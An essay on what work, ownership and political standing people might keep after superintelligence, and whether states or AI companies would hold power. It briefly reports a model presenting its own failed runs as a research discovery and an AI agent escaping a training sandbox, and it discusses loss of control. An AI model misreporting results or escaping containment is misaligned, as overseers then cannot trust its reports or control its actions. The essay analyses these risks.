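# Human roles and the balance of power between states and corporations after superintelligence

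## The two questions and what they assume

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and some researchers doubt that anyone will soon, but large corporations are funding the attempt. This raises two questions. What would people still contribute once machines did nearly all mental work better? And would power lie with states, corporations, or something else, such as the AI systems themselves?

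The questions belong together because governments and firms have so far needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If hardly anyone earned a wage, a government that relies on income tax would have to raise money elsewhere, most likely from the owners of the AI systems, who would gain new bargaining power. If states instead took over the AI companies, people's incomes would depend much more on politics than on wages or share prices.

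### Superintelligence and AGI

Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *The AI Balance of Power*, written by Segal for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, defines it as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. A system that outdid every physicist, lawyer and general but wrote poor novels would meet the first definition but not the second. The first is enough for questions about work and power, because control of an army, for example, does not depend on skill at writing fiction. Both definitions concern thinking, so neither requires a machine that can fix a boiler or lift a patient out of bed, although a superintelligence could presumably help to design one.

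Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the lower bar, is AI that can do all, or nearly all, economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. Writers use the term loosely. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick requires only that an AI match most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He points out that this leaves out dealing with other people and with the physical world, and therefore most actual jobs, since computer work is only part of them.

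The difference between AGI and superintelligence affects both questions. An employer choosing between a person and an equally good machine will compare what they cost. If the machine is superintelligent, the people who are supposed to check its work may also no longer be able to understand it.

### AI systems in November 2026

At the end of November 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies are frontier developers, meaning that they build the most capable models of their day. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its model solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. (The formalisation took a team of 1,000 AI agents, according to the newsletter writer Zvi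 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.) These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, but outside testers also rate it highly, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* places it first of 74 models. Both Fable 5.2 and Astra mostly fail at difficult professional work. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a test called GDPx from 206 deliberately hard tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, give GPT-6.2 Astra the top score, 19.3%, and Fable 5.2 16.4%, though safety filters that block some requests lower both scores. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and emphasises how unevenly its abilities are spread.

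The research group Epoch AI has tried the most direct check by giving models its own employees' work and grading the results as it would an employee's. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models of the moment, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could return no answer, then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models under study. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with six models, including the newest two, and again none met the standard for an employee. But AI can take over work of this kind abruptly. Epoch had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1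 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Many jobs may be lost over the last few points of the score, even if none are lost as it rises from 65% to 95%.

Researchers disagree about how fast the scores are improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the skills needed for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a separate METR investigation inside Anthropic put recent progress at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The investigation attributed most of the gain to AI doing AI research, which could in theory lead to a runaway "intelligence explosion". Outsiders cannot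 fully check this, because the published version omits some of the key findings. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam replies with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where models finish much shorter tasks than the well-known forecasts imply. The shortfall at OpenAI grew between June and October. Both sides could be right, since a model can improve quickly on tests and still struggle with the complications of an ordinary project. Segal reports that many leaders of the frontier companies think superintelligence is possible within three to five years if present trends hold, while other researchers are more sceptical. Because the two questions are conditional, they can be worth asking on either timetable.

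### The assumption that somebody is in control

Most participants in the debate assume that the systems will mostly do what some person or institution wants. This is usually called alignment, the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, pursues what people want. The assumption leaves open whose wants count, so a system that obeyed one general completely, against the wishes of everyone else in the country, would satisfy it. The word "mostly" also leaves room for accidents.

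OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent accidentally escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman went beyond the risk of accidents and argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Alignment and control are indeed different. A child with a devoted guardian, for example, may get everything that is good for her and still decide nothing, because she can neither judge the guardian's choices nor overrule them.

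Altman and Brockman want the developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and to loosen those limits as safeguards improve. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin observes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what penalty a company would face for ignoring it. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want its rivals bound, and says openly that its own pause was costly. These points don't refute the argument about control, but they do mean that the safeguard is so far only a suggestion.

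If the assumption fails, most of the debate about states and corporations no longer applies. A company would legally own a superintelligence it could not control, and a government that seized the company would not gain control either. Shares and votes would matter only as far as the systems left in place the institutions that honour them. Hendrycks and colleagues list loss of control beside rival states and terrorists as a threat to national security, and they note that one state's failure to control its AI would endanger every other state. The assumption is therefore demanding, because it has to hold wherever anyone runs such a system. People who accept it can still be pessimists, because humanity might lose its influence even if every machine did what its owner wanted.

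### Four things a person can be to an institution

The question "What would people still contribute?" conflates four roles a person can have in relation to an institution. A person can be a worker, whose labour the institution pays for, or an owner, who has a claim on what it earns. A person can also hold political authority, which is a share in deciding what the institution does. Finally, a person can be someone whose welfare counts, whom the institution protects or provides for whether or not they give it anything.

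Bridget, an invented citizen, is 51 and assesses claims for an insurance company in Leeds. She earns £40,000 a year and pays about £7,700 in income tax and national insurance. She has £50,000 in a fund that holds shares in hundreds of companies, which brings in about £1,500 a year. She votes in general elections, and the health service treats her when she is ill. Then the insurer buys an AI system that assesses claims better and for less, and she loses her job.

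She no longer has any standing as a worker. She may do better as an owner, since companies that no longer pay wages could make higher profits, but even if her dividends doubled to £3,000, they would be less than a tenth of her old pay. Her vote counts as much as before, the health service still treats her, and the police still come when she calls. But she now receives money from the treasury, whereas she used to pay it £7,700 a year.

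Other people hold the four standings in other combinations. A neighbour with £5 million in the same fund would hardly notice losing a job like Bridget's. A neighbour with no savings who lost that job would have only a vote and a claim on public help. A Polish colleague who never took British citizenship works and pays tax but cannot vote in a general election. Bridget's small grandson has no job, shares or vote, but the state spends a good deal on his welfare.

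The standings also differ in what a person can do with them. A worker can strike or leave. An owner can sell, or vote at company meetings, although Bridget's fund manager normally casts those votes for her. A voter can help to turn out a government. Having one's welfare count gives a person no such power, and it lasts only as long as other people's goodwill, the law or one of the other standings protects it. So the protection of Bridget's welfare would depend largely on whether her vote still had force once nobody needed her work. Optimists about the human role tend to think it would.

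### States and corporations

The usual definition of the state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who described it in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* as a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Others may use force, as a nightclub's doorman does, but only as far as the state permits. Law and taxation rest on that monopoly. A court's judgment binds the loser because bailiffs and police can enforce it, and a tax differs from a donation for the same reason.

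A corporation is a legal person that founders create under a state's law. It can own property, sign contracts, sue, and outlive its founders. Its shareholders own it, usually risk no more than the money they put in, and elect a board that appoints the managers. Anthropic offered its shares to the public in November 2026, as Zvi noted at the time, so even a saver like Bridget may come to own a small part of a frontier developer.

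Legally, the state has authority over the corporation, because it writes the law that makes a corporation exist and can amend that law or dissolve the company. But how far a government can use these powers depends on its knowledge, its resources and its own need for the company's product. A government needs to understand what it is regulating, and Segal judges that the leading AI companies understand their technology better than the regulators do. It also needs money and skilled staff. The United States government spent roughly $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, by Segal's figures, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The comparison is rough, since it omits military research and sets all private investment against government research alone, but no plausible correction would close the gap. A government may also need the company's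 product. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while relying on Anthropic's Claude to support American military operations in Iran.

Much also depends on which state is involved. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party commands China's technology firms. A small country that rents all its AI from abroad is in a much weaker position, because the supplier could cut it off in a dispute over tax. States have some physical advantage, since data centres need electricity and must stand on some state's territory. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI chips to take over much of population's role in national strength, because a chip running a capable agent does the work of an employee. Where companies own most of the chips, a government's strength would then depend on property it doesn't own. A practical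 test of which side is stronger is to see who gives way when they want different things, and how much the other loses by insisting.

There are seven views on the two questions, and some of them could be true together. For example, people could live on dividends in a country where the government and the AI companies had become hard to tell apart.

| Question | View | Central claim |
|---|---|---|
| What will people be? | Paid workers | People will still find paid work, because some tasks will be cheaper to leave to them or because customers will want a human being. |
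| | Owners and recipients | Wages will dwindle, and people will live on shares, public payments or both. |
| | Deciders | Machines will do the work, and people will keep the authority to set its aims. |
| | Bystanders | People will lose their influence step by step as institutions stop needing them. |
| Who will hold power? | States | Governments will take control of the AI companies, by ownership or by contracts and rules. |
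| | Companies | AI companies will outgrow the states that charter them. |
| | Both, merged | State and company power will fuse, so that neither clearly commands the other. |

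## The view that people will still have paid work

People who expect paid work to survive superintelligence accept that machines could displace workers in every occupation by doing the job better and for less money, but they deny that this would leave everybody without work. The economist Daniel Susskind supposes that machines outdo people at every economically useful task, including manual ones, which goes beyond what most writers mean by AGI. Even then, he argues, people would keep some tasks, because the machines would be more useful elsewhere, because some customers prefer a person, or because a person morally ought to do the job.

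### Comparative advantage

A person has a comparative advantage in making something if she gives up less of other output to make it than others would. She can have one even if others are better at everything. Susskind imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still buy his jumpers, because every hour he spent knitting would be an hour away from football. Economists usually apply the idea to trade. The United States may be better than Vietnam at both growing rice and building robots, and still do best to build the robots and buy the rice.

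Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or 50 meals, while a person can produce 1 design or 5 meals. The AI is a hundred times better at design but only ten times better at cooking. The AI gives up two designs for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design, so the person should cook. Her five meals save the AI six minutes, in which it can produce ten designs, whereas she would produce only one if she spent the hour designing.

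A restaurant won't pay her more for an hour's work than it would pay for the tenth of an AI-hour that could replace it. If an AI-hour costs $200, she can earn up to $20 an hour, or $800 in a 40-hour week. If it costs $2, she can earn at most 20 cents an hour, or $8 a week. Her comparative advantage is the same in both cases, so it can determine which job she should do but not whether she can live on the pay.

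Low pay may matter less if AI also makes everything cheap. If a meal took only AI time to produce, it would cost 4 cents at the lower price, and an hour's wage would still buy five. But meals also take ingredients, and she needs somewhere to live. So her standard of living depends largely on the price of things that AI can't simply make more of, such as land. Much of the disagreement between the formal models is about those prices.

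The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, expects people to keep earning well. He describes a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because his time is worth more spent on deals. Smith argues that AI systems would be in the same position, since something will always limit how many of them can run, perhaps the manufacture of chips. A restaurant that wanted an AI system to work in its kitchen would have to outbid companies that could use the system to design fusion reactors, so it might hire a person instead.

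This works as long as compute is scarce enough. But to hire an AI, the restaurant has to outbid only the least valuable current use of AI. Once there are enough chips for all the reactor work, the next hour of AI time goes to a less valuable use, and the price of an hour falls towards the cost of running the AI.

Recent estimates give evidence both for and against this view. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models. Even working around the clock, these agents would supply fewer hours than a billion full-time employees, and the world has more than three billion workers. But the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of performance on tests of maths, science and games of skill has fallen about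 thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, the price of the AI that replaces the cook would drop from $200 an hour to $2 in under two years, though cooking also takes a robot, which probably won't get cheaper as quickly. The trend is more worrying for office work like Bridget's, because the price of having a machine assess a claim falls each year while the task gets little harder.

The cook might not be hired even if she offered to work for nothing. A reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, points out that people may do worse work as well as slower work, that explaining a job to a person can take longer than an AI needs to do it, and that the remaining jobs may change faster than people can learn them. Smith's defenders answer that customers will accept worse work if it is much cheaper. But most work uses materials that cost money. Suppose the ingredients for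 the cook's five meals cost $10, and she spoils 3% more of them than the machine would. She would then waste 30 cents of ingredients an hour, more than the 20 cents of AI time she saves.

### Jobs that people want a person to do

Susskind's second reason is that customers often care who did the work and how. Some of their motives are aesthetic. Visitors admire the Sistine Chapel ceiling partly because a human painted it, and people buy hand-tailored suits and hand-brewed coffee out of a milder version of the same taste.

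Other customers value achievement, and chess is the best example. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Kasparov hoped that a person and a machine playing together, known as centaur chess, would still beat a machine alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, after a day of training itself, beat the best existing program over a hundred games without losing one, and it is no longer clear that a human partner adds anything. But people kept watching people play, and at the end of 2022 the New York Times reported that chess was more popular than at any time since the 1972 world championship. Chess is still a discouraging guide to employment, because only a few of the best players earn a living from its audience of millions, and most of the others pay to play.

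Susskind's last group of preferences concerns empathy. He thinks machines are already good at understanding what another person feels, but he sees no progress towards machines that feel it too. Somebody who is dying may want company that actually shares their distress. He also warns that professionals overestimate how much this preference protects their jobs. Shoppers once dealt with friendly cashiers, and taxpayers with accountants, but many turned out to want only to pay for their shopping and file their returns.

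The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable even in therapy or medicine. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a better doctor because the doctor was a machine. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their published comment on his chapter, reply that spectators pay to see athletes struggle. Both are probably right about their own examples, since a machine can provide the cure a parent wants but not the human contest a spectator wants.

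The important question is how much of the economy resembles sport. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, discusses the "relational sector" as one thing that might stay scarce. This is roughly the work in which contact with a person is part of the product. The sector could be small and still pay workers nearly as much in total as they earn now. If the economy grew tenfold and households spent 5% of their income on work they want a person to do, workers would share a sum equal to half of today's national income.

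The prices of handmade goods today are only a rough guide to whether buyers would pay extra for human work that machines could match. A hand-tailored suit usually fits better than a factory one, so its price reflects the better fit as well as the fact that a person made it. A stricter test would be whether buyers still chose the tailored suit when a machine-made one fit just as well and cost almost nothing.

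Susskind's third reason is moral. Many people think that a human ought to sentence a criminal, decide to fire a weapon or make a life-or-death medical choice, even if a machine would do it better. Some follow the philosopher Immanuel Kant in holding that only rational beings like us can exercise moral judgment, and that a machine merely copies it. Others want somebody who can answer for the decision, or see a kind of solidarity in one person judging another. Susskind also includes the job of deciding what values AI systems should have, which is a matter of authority as much as employment. The moral argument could protect these jobs even from very cheap machines. But a country needs few judges, and nobody seems to think that a human morally ought to assess Bridget's insurance claims.

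### The race between automation and investment

These reasons explain why some tasks might remain, but not what they would pay. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models that pay. It divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so a company cannot, for example, make up for missing deliveries with extra accounting.

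In this model people earn more than machines as long as people are scarcer. Let $K$ be the amount of capital, meaning machines and equipment, and $L$ the amount of labour, in units that do equal work. Labour stays scarce while the share of tasks that machines can do is below

$$\frac{K}{K+L}$$

The turning point comes when machines can do half of all tasks if there is as much capital as labour, and about 91% if there is ten times as much capital. Beyond that point, there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone, so some people have to do work that machines can also do, and competition brings all wages down to the cost of using a machine for the same work. The fall can be sudden. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise steeply until machines can do about four-fifths of the tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85%.

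Investment has the opposite effect, because extra machinery makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and simulate it under four assumptions.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without ever finishing | They keep rising, at about the pace of the past century |
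| Baseline AGI | Everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario the economy ends up growing by 18% a year while wages stand still.

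Korinek argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages can fall because automation goes too quickly, even if it is never complete. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can grow forever as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9%. Above 18%, investment cannot keep up with automation. Korinek's conclusion does not depend on the invented inputs behind these exact figures.

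The good outcomes in the model are fragile. If a tenth of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. But if AI speeds up invention, wages can start to rise again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh do not combine these two additions to the model.

They consider a government that deliberately keeps some jobs for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which they call "nostalgic" jobs. To make wages grow as fast as possible in the baseline AGI scenario, the government would leave automation alone for 14 years and then hold it back, so that wages kept growing instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would forgo almost everything it could have produced. Voters would have to care a great deal about earning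 their income, since the lost output could have given everyone a larger income without work.

### Why Restrepo thinks workers would not be missed

In Korinek and Suh's model, workers end up earning what it costs to have a machine do the same work. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, tries to work out how much that would be. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can do any task, with robots where necessary, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work probably includes producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. For supplementary work, he suggests crafts, hospitality, the work of the courts and possibly academic economics.

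Machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If people alone did some bottleneck task, their fixed output would limit all other output, so it would be worth putting machines on that task as well. This is consistent with comparative advantage, although that theory seems to require each side to specialise. In standard trade theory, a country vastly larger than its partner may make both goods, and its costs then set the prices.

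A worker's pay therefore has a ceiling:

$$\text{wage} \leq \text{price of compute} \times \text{compute needed to do the same work}$$

This generalizes the cook's tenth of an AI-hour. People who do bottleneck work earn exactly that much. People who do supplementary work without competition from machines earn less, and their relatively low pay keeps their jobs safe, because if they earned more, it would be worth replacing them.

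When wages are capped and compute keeps growing, workers' share of national income (the labour share) shrinks towards zero. Restrepo shows that this share cannot exceed people's share of the economy's total computing power, counting human work as the compute needed to replace it. Once machines had 99 times as much computing power as people, wages would be at most 1% of national income.

But 1% of an enormous economy could still be a lot of money. Restrepo imagines that some workers set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. Because they could always do this, he argues, workers as a group cannot earn less in the new economy than in the old one. The argument is about total wages, so particular workers could still lose badly. It also starts from an economy with no computing power. Thompson and colleagues object that workers might still lose in the move from today's partial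 automation to full automation, and that past automation has tended to lower wages when it took over the most expert parts of people's jobs.

Wages also depend on what delays automation. If it is a shortage of compute, people move out of each task gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If it is a shortage of good algorithms, a task can be automated almost overnight, and wages in an occupation drop when its last protected task is automated. Bridget would be much better off in the first case, since she would have time to find other work.

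Other economists have looked for a more lasting role for people in the model. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds essential physical tasks that machines find very hard. If the supply of compute eventually stops growing, the high cost of automating these tasks may be enough to keep people in those jobs. If compute grows forever, people keep the jobs only if at least one such task is impossible for machines at any price. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) rejects Restrepo's conclusion altogether, arguing that growth will depend on people to check the machines' work.

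### Land, energy and horses

Restrepo's zone without AGI needs land and energy, and its inhabitants would have to bid for them against the owners of machines. Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks that they could easily lose. He starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

$$Y = A L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a+b+c=1$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital, and $W$ is land or anything else that no one can make more of. An AI that fully replaces a worker counts as extra labour. If labour and capital both double while land stays the same, output less than doubles, and the wage falls. If $c$ is 0.1, each doubling cuts the wage by about 7%. After ten doublings, there is about a thousand times as much labour and capital, and the wage has halved.

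Better technology can make up for this. In the example, $A$ would only have to double over the whole period to keep wages level, a modest improvement for an economy with many artificial scientists. Barnett accepts that wages may hold up or rise for many years, but he doesn't think technology can improve for ever. Growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows down, scarcity will determine wages.

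In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers who could not feed themselves died and the survivors became scarce enough to earn a living. AI would remove this limit if it could do a person's work on less energy than a human body needs. Its owner could then pay more than the worker could for the land that grows her food, and use it to power computers. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125.

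Horses are the usual precedent cited against the view that comparative advantage will keep people in paid work. Horses always kept a comparative advantage in some tasks, but once engines were cheap enough, most horses' work no longer covered the cost of keeping them. According to Our World in Data, Europe now has about 90% fewer horses than in 1890.

People have several advantages that horses lacked. They have generally become more productive by using new machines, whereas a horse couldn't drive a lorry, though this advantage shrinks if lorries drive themselves. People can also own the machines and spend the profits on one another's services, so even a very rich owner might provide work for cooks, singers and nurses. Finally, people can vote. Smith accepts that AI could make energy too expensive for ordinary people, but expects governments to prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting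 the energy AI may use. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* observes that the guarantee of paid work would then come from politics rather than economics.

Restrepo also answers that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it did not, he argues, the total of wages and returns on land would still rise. That is more reassuring for Bridget, if she owns her house, than for a neighbour who rents. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse, because they will have income from other sources.

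### What wages and jobs can tell us so far

Past automation did not make people poor. By Smith's figures, the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. People also do a far wider range of jobs now than their ancestors did on farms. But there was always some work that machines could not do. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages that have been rising may keep rising forever or may be about to collapse, so we cannot tell from the historical record which to expect.

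Employment in 2025 and 2026 is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A company may keep its staff because AI cannot yet do their work, which is little evidence of what it would do if AI could. For example, comparative advantage did not stop Epoch AI from handing part of its chart-making to a model once the model could do it, though its employees had plenty of other work.

People have sometimes kept jobs that machines could already do because automation cost more. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision can handle, such as visual inspection. It found that human workers would remain cheaper for decades in many cases, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The thirteenfold annual fall in Epoch AI's tests is much faster. However, a company also has to pay to install a vision system and adapt it to the building, and those costs don't necessarily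 fall with the price of computing.

### Susskind's own doubts

Susskind does not think any of his three limits is secure. He grants that there may be too little demand for the remaining tasks to keep everyone in well-paid work. In some of his earlier models, machines leave people with a shrinking set of tasks and wages fall to zero. More optimistic models assume that the economy will keep creating new tasks at which people have the comparative advantage, but no economic law guarantees this.

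Preferences can change too. Few patients would insist on a human doctor if machines became much better, so a preference for human work may last only while the difference in results is small. People might even come to prefer a machine's work for its own sake. Susskind suggests that listeners may one day marvel at machine-made music that draws on the experience of all humanity, which no single composer could have had. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, by contrast, wrote in 1979 that a program could compose like the great composers only if it had made its own way through the world and known joy and loneliness.

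The moral limit is firmest for people who believe a human must do the task whatever the results. But many arguments for human judges and doctors depend partly on results, such as the claim that people can explain their decisions better. Those arguments get weaker as machines improve, and doctors who have to justify a diagnosis often appeal to instinct anyway. Susskind expects even people who insist on a human whatever the results to come under pressure, because they would have to tell an innocent defendant why he should face a human judge when a machine would be less likely to convict him.

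## The view that people will live as owners and recipients of income

If wages dwindled, somebody would still own the machines' output. People could live without working if they owned some of the machines, or if the owners had to pay them. Pensioners, heirs and small children already live like this. There would probably be enough for everyone, since if the economy grew tenfold, a tenth of its output would equal everything it produces today. The hard part is getting a share to people who start with little, and making sure they keep it.

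### Why inequality could grow without limit

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect that without heavy redistribution, nearly everything would end up with the people who were richest when machines took over, or with their heirs. They build on the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Most economists rejected this as an account of the past, because an owner who kept buying hammers eventually ran out of hands to swing them. Each new hammer then earned less, and wages rose as owners competed for workers. Once robots can swing the hammers, an owner can keep adding both without running short of labor.

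Americans would start from very unequal positions. Among households, the wealthiest 1% own 54% of public shares and the poorer half own 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares. The poorer half have about half their wealth in houses, which aren't used to build or run AI. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for American incomes is now 0.42, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could lead to a coefficient such as 0.95, even if everybody saved the same share of their income and earned the same return.

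In practice some people would save more, and the gap would keep widening. If a family starts with wealth $W_0$, earns a return $r$ and reinvests a share $s$ of what it earns, then after $t$ years it has

$$W_t = W_0(1 + sr)^t$$

Suppose two families each start with £100,000 and earn 20% a year. One reinvests 80% of its returns and the other 40%. After 50 years the first has about £167 million and the second £4.7 million. Neither is poor, but the second now owns less than 3% of their combined wealth. A family that started with nothing still has nothing, because it has no wage to save from.

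The rich may also get better returns, since they can invest in companies before they go public. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 let small savers buy shares in one such company, but investors had already valued it at $965 billion by June.

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a high tax on capital that rises with wealth and applies worldwide. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby. People care less about money they leave behind than about money they will spend, so a tax on bequests should reduce saving by less than other taxes on wealth would.

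The tax has to be worldwide because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, and one raises its tax, so owners put all their new investment into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and after a year if it earns 100%. Owners can't move land abroad, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, which limits what a tax on them could raise. Trammell and Patel admit that their tax would slow growth, and they have only a faint hope that governments could agree on it.

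### Objections to the forecast and the tax

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise a great deal, but he thinks it would approach 100% only under extreme conditions. Either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or building another machine would have to remain worthwhile however many already existed. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete, and savers might want another 3% for waiting. New machines would then have to keep earning at least 33% a year indefinitely. If returns fell below that, owners would stop adding machines while workers still earned part of national income.

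This is a good objection to the claim that owners would get practically everything. But Albrecht allows that capital might take 70% or 80% of income. That would leave workers with 20% or 30%, half or less of the around 60% they get now.

He also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers for as long as they have wages. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax and the government takes half of the return, machines have to earn 8% before tax, so companies build fewer of them. Workers with fewer machines produce less, and their pay falls. A worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it.

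The objection gets weaker as wages disappear. Someone with no wage to lose would gain from almost any payment, although slower growth would make later payments smaller. So a government could do harm by introducing the tax decades too early. Trammell and Patel added to their essay in January that a flat tax on consumption would not discourage saving, but they don't think it would stop ownership from becoming concentrated.

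In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson questions whether it would matter who owned the robots. If robots could do every job, he argues, everyone could have every material thing they wanted. He thinks the worry about ownership is about envy, since people judge what they have by what others have. If envy survives, he argues, so will the desire for human company and human art, and that desire will give people work.

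Thompson may be right about envy, but robots that could provide for everybody would do so only if their owners chose to allow it or were forced to. Some things, such as the best beaches and political influence, would also stay scarce, and the richest people could outbid everyone else for them.

### Shares of one's own

Bridget's £50,000 of shares pay £1,500 a year in dividends, which would have to grow about 27-fold to replace her £40,000 salary. If they grew by 18% a year, as fast as the whole economy in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, that would take 20 years, and she would be 71. Her neighbour, who has no savings, would still have no dividends.

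A government could give shares to everyone, an idea known as universal basic capital. In the interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas likes that people would own property instead of depending on a cheque, but he thinks it would be hard to choose the right shares. Patel's example is a portfolio of Anthropic shares that becomes worthless when an obscure robotics company takes over the economy. A very broad portfolio would reduce this risk, but it could not include companies not yet founded. Trammell suggests that the government buy the shares with money from a broad tax, which would avoid singling out a few companies that voters happen to have heard of.

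### Three American plans for a public stake

A public wealth fund holds investments for all citizens and may pay them a dividend, as Alaska's does from oil money. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an AI fund in June 2026. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would have to give the fund half its stock. Sanders expects the fund to hold nearly $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or slightly more than $1,000 per American. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) wrongly describes this annual payment as monthly, which would require a fund twelve times as large. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares.

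Reason points out that the levy would also reach companies such as Nvidia, Tesla and Dell. The government would receive part of any later share issue to keep its stake at half. Sanders says that the public couldn't lose money even if the AI bubble burst. Taxpayers would not have bought the shares, but if share prices halved and stayed low, the payments would too. The levy might also lower share prices, because investors would wonder whether the government would take more later. The bill does not appear to have progressed since June.

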